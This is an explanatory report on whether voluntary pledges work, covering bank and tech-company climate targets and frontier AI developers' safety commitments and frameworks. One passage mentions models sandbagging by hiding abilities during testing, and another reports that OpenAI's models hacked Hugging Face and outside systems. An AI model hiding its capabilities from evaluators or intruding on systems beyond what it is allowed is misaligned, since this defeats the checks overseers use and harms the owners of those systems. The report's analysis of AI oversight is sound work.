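A company can weaken a target without drawing much attention by replacing it with a range, because the old figure remains at one end. Tatlow suggests that companies should announce changes as prominently as the original targets and keep old versions online. Most countries do not require companies to do either.

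### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A bank's offices and branches emit little. Most of its climate impact comes from "financed emissions", the emissions of the companies it lends to, which count as part of its Scope 3. If one bank stops lending to an oil company, the company may just borrow from a competitor, so banks had good reason to make their net-zero pledges together.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in April 2021 with 43 banks and UN backing. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. They had 18 months after joining to set their first 2030 targets, and three years to set targets for the rest of their carbon-intensive sectors. By 2024 the alliance had nearly 150 members, including the six largest American banks.

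Joint commitments made the Net-Zero Banking Alliance useful but also legally vulnerable, because antitrust law bans competitors from agreeing to refuse business to a customer. In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 states, nearly all Republican, demanded documents from six American banks about their membership. Texas, which restricts state business with companies that boycott fossil fuels, also investigated members.

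The banks had a reasonable defence, because the alliance let each member set its own targets and choose its own customers, and did not require any member to stop lending to anyone. But a bank could decide to leave without thinking it would lose in court. Members faced legal bills, questions from Congress and perhaps the loss of business in Texas. A bank that left gave up very little, since it could keep its targets and say so.

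The insurance industry's net-zero alliance lost most of its big members in 2023, after a letter from Republican attorneys general, and closed the following year.

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, six large American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Goldman Sachs left first, on 6 December, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and, on 7 January 2025, JPMorgan Chase. Canada's largest banks left that month, and several Japanese banks soon after.

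Each exit made it harder for the rest to stay. Fewer members remained to share the political attention, and European banks bound by the rules now competed with American banks that were not. Thomas Hale describes catalytic cooperation, in which each early mover makes it easier for the next to act, and evidently the same process can also happen in reverse.

In April 2025 the remaining members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to drop the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C, allowing them to aim for "well below" 2°C instead. The change was meant to keep banks in the alliance, but HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. On 27 August the alliance paused its activities and asked members to vote on ending its membership structure and turning its guidance into a framework that any bank could use (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025). They agreed, and the alliance closed at the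 start of October.

Loosening the rules did not save the alliance, probably because strict rules were not the main reason banks left. A bank worried about an antitrust investigation faces the same risk whether it has agreed with its competitors on 1.5°C or 2°C.

Some asset managers also withdrew from their net-zero group. Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. BlackRock left in January 2025, and a few days later the initiative suspended its activities to review its rules.

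### What the banks did with their own targets

Many of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate goals, but Wells Fargo dropped its targets for financed emissions about two months after leaving. Tatlow found the change in a drop-down section of a web page, where the bank used words such as "discontinued" and "adjusting".

Membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did not stop HSBC and UBS from weakening their targets before they left. HSBC had promised net zero by 2030 for its operations, travel and supply chain, but in February 2025 it moved the date to 2050. That spring, UBS postponed a 2025 target to 2035. These targets covered the banks' own activities, a small part of their footprint but the part they control most directly.

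TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), a review by researchers at the London School of Economics, assessed 36 of the world's largest banks, many of them former members. Over three years the banks reduced their ambition overall, and some cancelled commitments, targets and policies. No bank in the review set a new 2030 target in 2026. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) quotes Algirdas Brochard, one of the review's authors, as describing "a clear slowing down and, in some cases, retreat".

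The lack of new 2030 targets is weaker evidence of retreat than the cancelled policies are. Banks that joined the alliance in 2021 had to set all their 2030 targets by 2024, so a slowdown was likely anyway. According to the review, target-setting peaked in 2022 and 2023, before the American banks left. But banks still had sectors left to cover, since few had set targets for chemicals, food or the coal used in steelmaking.

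Thirty of the 36 banks also still list climate change as a key risk to themselves, but only seven, all European, disclose the accounting assumptions they use to quantify it. The next section examines whether the alliance changed any bank's lending while it lasted.

### Microsoft, Google and the data-centre race

Politics did most of the damage to the banks' pledges. At Microsoft and Google the pressure came from a commercial opportunity.

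Microsoft and Google made their main climate promises before the AI boom. In January 2020 Microsoft promised to be "carbon negative" by 2030, removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and to remove by 2050 as much as it had emitted since its founding. In 2021 Google set a goal of reaching net zero across its operations and value chain by 2030, and of halving its emissions from their 2019 level by then.

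Microsoft and Google then began building data centres rapidly. Microsoft's emissions in the year to June 2024 were 23% above their 2020 level, according to its 2025 sustainability report. Google's 2024 emissions were 11.5 million tonnes, 51% above their 2019 level, according to its 2025 environmental report.

To meet its target, Google would therefore have to cut its emissions by two-thirds in six years, or about 17% a year. The companies that Jiang and colleagues studied had promised cuts averaging 3% a year.

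Much of the growth is in Scope 3. Between 2020 and 2023, Microsoft's emissions from its own operations and purchased energy fell by about 6%, while its Scope 3 emissions rose by about 31%, largely because data centres need steel, concrete and chips. The companies also calculate their emissions from purchased energy using the clean power they contract to buy, even where a data centre runs partly on gas-fired power from the grid. Their emissions are much higher when calculated from the physical mix of power on the local grid.

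Microsoft voluntarily charges its own divisions for their emissions, but the fee is small compared with the cost of a data centre. Aldy and colleagues list it at $15 a tonne, and $100 for air travel. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If all of that came from gas, at about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 350,000 tonnes, and the fee would be about $5.3 million. A data centre of that size, filled with AI chips, costs billions of dollars. The fee could lead a manager to choose a cleaner electricity contract, but it is too small to lead anyone to build less.

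The companies' wording has also changed. In 2023, Google stopped calling its operations carbon neutral, a claim that had relied on offsets. Its 2025 report calls the 2030 goals "climate moonshots" and warns that they have become harder to achieve. The report also introduced a measure called "ambition-based" emissions, which leaves out some Scope 3 categories, so the 11.5 million tonnes is smaller than Google's full footprint. Microsoft kept its 2030 goal in its 2025 report, but its president, Brad Smith, had said in 2024 that the moon was five times as far away as in 2020 because of AI's demand for electricity.

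The two companies deserve some credit for publishing the rising figures, and Google made its pledge more honest by dropping a claim based on cheap offsets. They are also among the largest corporate buyers of clean power, so some wind and solar farms probably exist because of their targets. But neither company slowed its building programme to protect its climate goal. In June 2025, Carbon Market Watch and the NewClimate Institute rated the climate strategies of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as "poor", and gave the same rating to the emissions targets of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*.

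## Whether pledges cut emissions that would not have fallen anyway

Most of the companies that reported on their 2020 targets had met them, but a company can meet a target through emissions cuts that would have happened anyway. Pledges therefore face the same test as carbon credits, which is whether the cuts are additional.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a pledge. Researchers estimate it from companies that made no pledge, but similar enough companies are hard to find.

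### Why a met target proves little

Suppose the brewery pledged to cut its 200 tonnes of Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 25% over five years, and cut them by 27%, to 146 tonnes. Over the same five years, similar breweries that pledged nothing cut theirs by 20%, to 160 tonnes. The pledge accounts for at most seven percentage points of the brewery's cut, or 14 of the 54 tonnes.

The other breweries could have got their 20% cut without doing anything. Electricity accounts for 80 of each brewery's 200 tonnes of emissions. If the local utility replaces coal with wind and halves the emissions from each unit of power, every brewery on the grid emits 40 tonnes less.

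Even seven points may overstate the pledge's effect, because firms that pledge are often already cutting emissions. If the brewery's emissions were falling one point a year faster than its rivals' before it pledged, that existing trend would account for five of the seven points, leaving two.

There is good evidence of this kind of selection. According to the literature review in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, companies that have already set and met ambitious targets are more likely to seek approval from the SBTi. In 2021, Giesekam and colleagues noted that many approved targets were met within a year of approval, and asked whether this reflected "inspired rapid action or rewarded historical achievement".

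By the same reasoning, a pledge can reduce emissions even if the firm misses its target. If a firm pledges a 25% cut and achieves 15% while its rivals' emissions grow by 5%, the pledge may have kept its emissions 20 percentage points lower than they would have been.

The usual test is a difference-in-differences:

effect = change among pledgers − change among non-pledgers = (−27%) − (−20%) = −7 points

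Comparing the change in pledgers' emissions with the change in non-pledgers' emissions correctly measures the effect of a pledge only if the two groups' emissions would have moved in parallel without it. Researchers check whether they did so in the years before the pledge, and often match each pledger with a non-pledger of similar size and emissions record.

### Cities that joined C40

The progress C40 reports for its members might have been just as good without the network. Lot, Goyal and Hoppe (2025) compared C40 members with other cities in *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?*, using annual figures from 2002 to 2018 for 795 cities in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only 43 of the cities were C40 members, and 40 of those joined during the period.

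The average member emitted 32.7 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide a year and the average non-member 3.8 Mt, so comparing them directly would mean little. The main model controls for each city's usual level of emissions and for anything that affected all cities in the same year, such as a recession. It also adjusts for population, income, weather and the quality of national government, and allows each city its own long-run trend. It then tests whether a city's emissions departed from their expected path after it joined.

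The study found no significant change in total or per-head emissions, even when allowing up to three years for membership to take effect. Two other methods, designed for groups whose members join in different years, also showed no significant change.

One of those methods did find that emissions fell by about 2 Mt in the year before a city joined. Cities may have made cuts to qualify, in which case the test misses part of C40's effect. Or C40 may have recruited cities whose emissions were already falling. Lot and colleagues cannot tell which, but the first explanation is hard to believe for the cities that joined in 2005, because C40 was founded that year.

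The emissions data are a bigger problem. The researchers had good reason to avoid relying on cities' own reports, since they cite a study finding that C40 cities may systematically underreport their emissions. They instead used ODIAC, a dataset that distributes national fossil fuel emissions across a map, mainly according to how brightly places shine at night. If Copenhagen replaced its gas boilers with heat pumps, its streets would stay just as bright, so the dataset would spread much of the small fall in Denmark's total among other Danish cities, including those in the comparison group.

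Lot and colleagues found that ODIAC's emissions figures correlate strongly with those reported by cities. But large cities emit more than small ones in any dataset, so a strong correlation does not show that ODIAC can track changes in one city's emissions from year to year.

Their interviews and documents from two member cities show more about what C40 does. In Bogotá, C40 provided staff and technical help and encouraged higher targets, but the city had carried out none of its planned projects and its emissions rose. Copenhagen's emissions fell and about half of its plans were under way, but the city had strong climate policies before it joined and benefited from unexpectedly fast growth in wind power and biomass across Denmark. Membership raised or maintained ambition in both cities, but how much each city did depended on money, national policy and changes of political leadership.

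### Companies with approved targets

In *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, Sun, Jia and Oliva compared 377 listed companies that had an SBTi-approved target with 377 that did not. They matched the two groups on revenue, number of employees, profit margin, environmental rating and past emissions, then followed their Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2011 to 2021.

Companies with targets emitted about 8.5% less than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated reduction grew from about 3% in the first year after approval to about 25% in the fourth, though neither figure was significant. In the fifth year it reached 52% and was significant, but only six companies had had their targets that long.

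With stricter matching, which kept only 172 of the companies with targets, the estimated cut was about 9% and significant. The researchers reasonably call their evidence mixed. Their main estimate may be slightly too low because they adjusted for each company's environmental rating, which partly depends on emissions. But selection could still be inflating it, since matching can only remove differences that the researchers measured. For example, a company already planning to replace its boilers might well have sought SBTi approval at the same time.

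Most of the companies in the study had their targets approved in 2020 or 2021, so the data cover only the first year or so of those targets, during a pandemic. None of the 23 energy companies in the sample had an approved target, so the study provides no evidence of how a target would affect an oil producer.

### Banks that joined the alliance

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used much better data, the European Central Bank's register of nearly every loan above €25,000 to a company in the euro area. It followed 331 banking groups from 2018 to 2023, including 34 that had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

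Lending to steelmakers may fall because banks turn them away or because steelmakers want less money. The researchers used a triple difference to separate these causes, comparing two kinds of borrower as well as two kinds of bank.

Suppose a bank joins the alliance and sets a target for steel. Its lending then grows by 4% to a steelmaker and 10% to a software company, while a bank outside the alliance increases its lending to the same companies by 3% and 7%, respectively. The member's lending grew one percentage point faster than the outsider's for steel and three points faster for software, so the estimated shift away from steel is two points. A slump in steel would not distort this estimate much, since it would reduce the steelmaker's borrowing from both banks.

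Member banks lent about as much as before to the sectors they had promised to clean up, and charged those sectors about the same interest. They were three percentage points more likely than other banks to take on a new borrower in a targeted sector, and less than one point more likely to drop an existing one.

The choice of method affected the results most for green lending. When the researchers compared loans from different banks to the same company, they found no increase in alliance members' lending to industries the EU classes as sustainable. Without that comparison, members appeared to have raised this lending by 4–5%. The difference suggests that these companies had been asking for more credit and that the alliance had little to do with the increase.

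Banks can also reduce emissions without shifting their lending, by pressing their borrowers to change. Companies whose main lender joined were no more likely to set an SBTi-approved target, but this is weak evidence because only about 200 borrowers in the register had such a target by 2023. A better test used 844 companies in the EU's carbon market, which must monitor their emissions and buy allowances. Companies whose main lender had joined did not cut emissions significantly more than the others.

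Members' environmental, social and governance ratings rose by more than half a grade after they joined, so they were rewarded for a pledge that had not yet changed their lending.

The most serious limitation is that the alliance was only two years old when the data ended, and its first targets were for 2030. Emil Verner acknowledged in MIT Sloan's *Banks are making climate commitments, but are they actually making a difference?* (2024) that banks still had time, and said they can change their lending very quickly. The alliance closed in 2025, so nobody will find out whether its members would have changed their lending in time.

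### More favourable evidence from Europe

The most encouraging figures come from the EU Covenant of Mayors, the European branch of the Global Covenant. Angel Hsu, a public policy researcher, and her colleagues studied 1,066 of its cities (*Are European cities delivering on their climate commitments?*, Carbon Brief, 2020). The cities had promised to cut emissions by 24% on average and had achieved about 15%. About 60% of them were on track for their 2020 targets, assuming they kept cutting at the same rate.

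That assumption is generous for some of them. Two of the success stories are Glasgow, with figures for 2006 to 2012, and the small Spanish municipality of Murtas, with figures for 2007 to 2012. Both periods include the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when factories closed and people drove less.

Being on track also doesn't show whether a city's emissions would have fallen without its pledge. The researchers compared each city with its country and found that about 40% were cutting emissions faster than the national trend. The rest were not, so most of these cities show no sign of additional cuts even on this simple test.

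Of the more than 9,000 cities that had signed the Covenant, only about 11% had reported emissions for two different years, the minimum needed to measure progress. Known on-track cities were therefore about 7% of all signatories. Like the companies whose 2020 targets disappeared, the cities that did not report enough data have probably done worse.

The reports are inconsistent because cities choose which sources to include and how to calculate emissions, and the Covenant does not ask them to count plants already covered by the EU carbon market. Lyon, with 445,000 people, reported emissions of about 22,000 tonnes, or less than 0.05 tonnes per person, when the French average was 5.4. A city can also appear to make progress because it changed its method between two reports.

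In *Predicting European cities' climate mitigation performance using machine learning* (2022), Hsu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on the emissions that about 6,000 Covenant cities had reported. They then used population, ODIAC's map and other data to estimate emissions for more than 90,000 local areas. From 2001 to 2018, emissions per person fell by 0.96% a year in Covenant cities and rose by 0.18% a year elsewhere.

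But the Covenant was founded in 2008, so it cannot explain the first seven years of that gap. Between 2005 and 2018 the gap was smaller, at about 0.7 points a year. Covenant cities are also about eight times as large on average as the other places, and Hsu and colleagues say they cannot show that joining caused the gap.

There is better evidence on Hinku, a Finnish network whose 99 member municipalities aim to cut emissions by 80% by 2030, according to the Finnish Environment Institute. The institute's researchers use a consistent method to calculate emissions for Finnish municipalities. Using those figures, *Impact of a climate network* (Karhinen, Peltomaa and colleagues, 2021) estimates that members' emissions were 3.1% lower than they would have been without the network, after adjusting for infrastructure, population and weather (figure from the Finnish Environment Institute's 2021 announcement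 of the study).

The headline figure for the same network, a cut of nearly a third, is about ten times as large as the 3.1% effect. PEER's *Hinku municipalities reduce climate emissions by nearly a third in eight years* reports that emissions from electric heating fell by 50% and those from household electricity by 41%, but those from transport by only 16%. A cleaner national grid would produce cuts concentrated in electricity. If members' emissions fell from 100 to 70, and the network made them 3.1% lower, they would have reached about 72 without it, so the network would account for roughly two of the 30 points. The two figures come from separate analyses and may not cover the same years, but those differences can't explain so wide a gap.

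Karhinen, Riekkinen and Saikku warn in *Seeking the effectiveness of Hinku status* against crediting municipal climate work with changes caused by the market or the population. Their caution makes their estimate more believable, though their institute also coordinates the Hinku network and has an interest in its success.

The main favourable study of companies is Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim (2021), which *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* also reviews. Companies that adopted SBTi-approved targets set themselves harder goals, invested more in projects to cut carbon, and reported larger savings from them. This is evidence that targets can change how companies spend money. But the companies estimated the savings themselves, and a project can save carbon while growth elsewhere in the company raises its total emissions. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) found that companies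 committed to such targets did not necessarily do better than others on direct emissions. Their sample included companies whose targets the SBTi had not yet approved, and these companies may have been less serious.

### What a null result shows

A finding of no significant effect means the data could not distinguish the effect from zero. There may have been no effect, or the study may have been too imprecise to detect it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, helps to tell these apart. The table gives the estimates as percentages.

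| Study | What it tested | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot and colleagues | Emissions of the average C40 member | +1.7% | −2.5% to +6.0% |
| *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* | Scope 1 and 2 emissions of companies with approved targets | −8.5% | about −16% to 0% |
| Sastry and colleagues | Lending to targeted sectors | +1.2% | −2.7% to +5.2% |
| Sastry and colleagues | Lending to mining, oil and gas companies in the euro area | −0.9% | −12.5% to +12.2% |
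| Sastry and colleagues | Emissions of borrowers in the EU carbon market | −1.4% | −7.2% to +4.7% |
| Sastry and colleagues | Project loans for renewable power | +8.6% | −27% to +62% |

The study gives good evidence that members cut lending to targeted sectors little, if at all, because the interval excludes a cut of more than 2.7% relative to other banks. Sastry and colleagues write that their estimates "rule out even moderate-sized effects", which is true of this test but not of all their tests. The study could not have confirmed a 50% increase in members' lending for wind and solar farms. The mining estimate is also imprecise, although a separate test of lending worldwide ruled out a relative fall of more than about 4%.

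The test of borrowers' emissions makes a large effect unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one. The companies with 2020 targets had promised cuts of about 3% a year. If pressure from a bank had increased those cuts by one percentage point a year, borrowers' emissions would have been about 2% lower after two years, which is well inside the interval.

For companies with approved targets, the best estimate is a substantial cut, equal to almost three years of progress at 3% a year, and the interval only just reaches zero. Summarizing this result as "no significant effect" is misleading. A larger sample followed for longer could easily show a clear cut, or show that the early adopters were unusual.

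The C40 interval is less informative than its narrow width suggests because it covers chance variation but not the faults in the emissions data, which probably push the estimate towards zero. The percentages also depend on an average dominated by a few very large emitters, such as Tokyo, which emitted up to 195 Mt a year. For a member that emits 10 Mt, the lower end of the interval would be a cut of about 8%. An effect the size of Hinku's 3.1% lies just outside the main model's interval but inside those of the other two methods. C40 membership therefore probably did not bring large cuts on average, but the study has too little statistical power to show whether it brought small ones.

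All three studies would also miss some ways pledges might work. If C40's members help pass a national law, emissions fall in member and non-member cities alike, so comparing the two groups does not show the effect. The same happens when a company without a target copies a rival that has one. Supporters of catalytic cooperation would say these effects matter most. They may be right, but the effects need separate evidence, because a study that found no difference cannot show that they exist.

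### Which targets go with larger cuts

According to the review in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer (2019) found that significant emissions cuts were associated with targets for total emissions, more ambitious targets, and longer-running targets. The first result is unsurprising because intensity targets are weak. Longer-running targets may do better because they leave time for large investments, such as replacing a furnace at the end of its life.

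Companies choose their own targets, though, so these patterns may reflect differences between companies more than the effects of the targets. A company that already expects its emissions to fall by 40% can safely promise a 40% cut. A regulator who imposed the same target on a less willing company might get a much smaller cut.

The evidence on ambition is less consistent for cities. In the 2020 Covenant study, cities with targets above 21% cut emissions per person more slowly than the others, by about half a percentage point a year. In the 2022 study, which covered many more cities but relied on modelled emissions, cities aiming beyond the EU's 20% goal cut emissions faster, by 1.4% a year compared with 0.6%.

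Reporting was more clearly associated with cuts. In the 2022 estimates, Covenant cities that had published at least one emissions inventory cut emissions per person by 1.3% a year. In those that had signed up but never reported, emissions rose by 0.2% a year, almost the same rate as in places that had never joined. Measuring emissions may help a city find savings, or capable and committed cities may simply be more likely to measure them.

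## What frontier AI developers have promised and how much they have done

Frontier AI developers mostly promise to follow practices such as testing a model before release or protecting it from theft, whereas climate pledges set emissions targets. Almost all the evidence on whether developers keep these promises comes from their own publications.

### The White House commitments

The Biden administration collected its promises in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each company made the same eight commitments:

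1. Test models for dangerous abilities, using both its own staff and outsiders, a practice called red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that audio or images came from AI.
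6. Publish what its models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4, so it did not apply to products the signatories already sold. When the second group joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This brought in companies well behind the leaders, including some that barely develop models, and they made the same promises about guarding weights as OpenAI.

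The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. People who support climate pledges as a route to law would want pledges to include this condition. But the White House created no way to monitor the promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call this a key design flaw. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

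### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed at first. Many had also signed at the White House, but the new signatories included Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI in China. Later signatories, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, brought the total to 20.

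AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a clause that goes much further than anything in the White House list. If a company cannot reduce a model's severe risks to a tolerable level, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The climate equivalent would be an oil company promising to leave a field undeveloped unless it could capture the emissions.

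Each company decides for itself what level of risk is intolerable and judges whether its own model stays below it. Its home government contributes "as appropriate". The Paris Agreement gives countries similar freedom to set their own targets.

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The commitments ask each company to set out:

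- how it assesses risks over a model's life, including before deployment;
- the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, how it chose them, and specific examples;
- how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks below the thresholds;
- what it will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in all this.

A company that later changes its approach is supposed to say so publicly and give its reasons. It can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but it should share those with its home government or another trusted body.

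### The promises of 2026

Companies made their next round of promises at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and these had little to do with dangerous models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian developers agreed to improve how they measure AI's use in the economy and evaluate it across languages and cultures, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. *Time* noted that the text did not explicitly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on AI risk.

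Attention returned to AI risk that autumn, after OpenAI's models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 29 September President Trump hosted a lunch at which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord asks for four layers of checks, some by outside auditors and an independent committee of the company's board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

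*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord himself. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of promises, sent guests to the lunch but did not sign the accord.

The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

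| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Sign up an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance | End of January 2027 |

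These promises are easier to check than most of those made in 2023, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that signs a contract with one by 1 January will have kept that promise whatever the auditor later finds.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and two colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. The eight commitments are too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff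 who need it.

They then searched each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and other publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point if its own documents were enough to show that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 52%.

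Companies that signed in July 2023 scored about 25 points higher on average than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues think this is more likely because the early signers' business already fitted the promises than because they had two more months to publish something. Both groups had more than 15 months. Climate researchers found the same pattern among companies that sought approval for targets they had nearly reached.

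The results for individual indicators vary far more than the average suggests.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of its models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
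| Red-team for every risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that took little effort or helped sales. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, and all 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

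Rewards for outsiders who report flaws don't fit this explanation. They are fairly cheap, and companies have good reason to advertise them, because nobody will claim a reward they haven't heard of. Yet the average score was 34%, and half the companies scored zero.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored highest on watermarking, at 92%. The scoring rules raised that figure by giving full marks to the eight of the 16 companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The other eight still averaged about 84%, which is higher than the average for any other commitment.

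Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, at 17%. Eleven got zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, and none got all three points. Some of the 11 largely build on other companies' models and may have few weights worth stealing, but that doesn't excuse Meta, which trains its own models.

An earlier survey had similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking, but less progress on sharing information and on the reporting of flaws by outsiders.

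### Disclosure and conduct

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. A developer that kept its weights on isolated computers and vetted every employee with access would score 0 out of 3 if it published nothing about these measures because a description would help a thief. A developer whose engineers shared passwords would score 3 if it published a good page about its access rules and insider-threat programme.

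The first developer hasn't broken its word by staying silent, because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. The 17% therefore shows that companies gave the public very little reason to trust their security, and several of them could still have had good security. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and at least one company met each indicator, so the other companies could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

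The scoring can also overstate a company's performance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers used only what companies chose to publish, so they also left out leaks and press reports, through which bad conduct usually becomes known. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 83%, which is based on documents from before 2025, but a score based only on company publications could not have reflected such an episode in any year.

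The scores also don't measure whether signing changed anything. OpenAI would have earned the same 25 points if it had planned all 25 things before the White House contacted it. The climate studies could compare companies that pledged with similar companies that didn't, but most of the leading American AI developers signed, so there are few companies to compare them with. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each promise, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed.

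### How a safety framework works

The frameworks promised at Seoul are more specific than the White House commitments. Each is a set of if-then rules with four parts: a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, the safeguards required once it has, and a rule for what happens if those safeguards are missing.

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals break into company networks. An invented framework might have these parts:

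- The threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help.
- For the test, staff let the model loose on a simulated network 20 times, and two successes count as reaching the threshold.
- The safeguards are filters that stop at least 95% of the attack requests sent by a team of hired hackers, and storage for the weights that could resist a criminal gang.
- Under the rule, the company does not release the model until both safeguards are in place, and it stops further training if it cannot secure the weights.

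The model breaks in on three of 20 attempts, so it needs the safeguards. The hired hackers send 200 requests, and the filters stop 188 of them, or 94%. The company must hold the model back until the filters stop at least 190.

A company that falls short of its published 95% requirement can improve its filters, as the framework intends, or lower the requirement to 90% and release the model the same day. Publishing the figure in advance doesn't prevent the company from lowering it, but it lets outsiders see the change.

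The other rules apply only if the test detects the danger. The model might do much better once customers connect it to better software, so a careful developer sets its trigger well below the level that would be dangerous. The model might also hide its abilities during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

A net-zero pledge must be met by a set date, but this kind of promise applies only when a test result triggers it. A developer whose models never reach a threshold can comply fully with its framework just by testing them. Most frameworks could therefore have a clean record without anyone knowing whether the companies would keep the more demanding part of the promise.

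### Who met the Paris deadline

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, before the summit. These three companies had already done most of what they were promising, so the deadline could change more at companies that had no framework yet. The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent scientists, dates Naver's framework to 2024 and Amazon's to 2025.

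An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year. The clustering around the deadline suggests that the Seoul promise had an effect, but doesn't prove it, because the EU was writing rules for the same developers at the time and would soon ask many of them for a framework anyway.

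Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework by then, nine months after the deadline. They included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) publish one.

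Within nine months of the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had kept the easiest part of the Seoul promise, which was to publish a document. Almost the same share of companies, 61%, are known to have met their 2020 climate targets, but they had to cut their emissions to do so.

### What reviewers found in the frameworks

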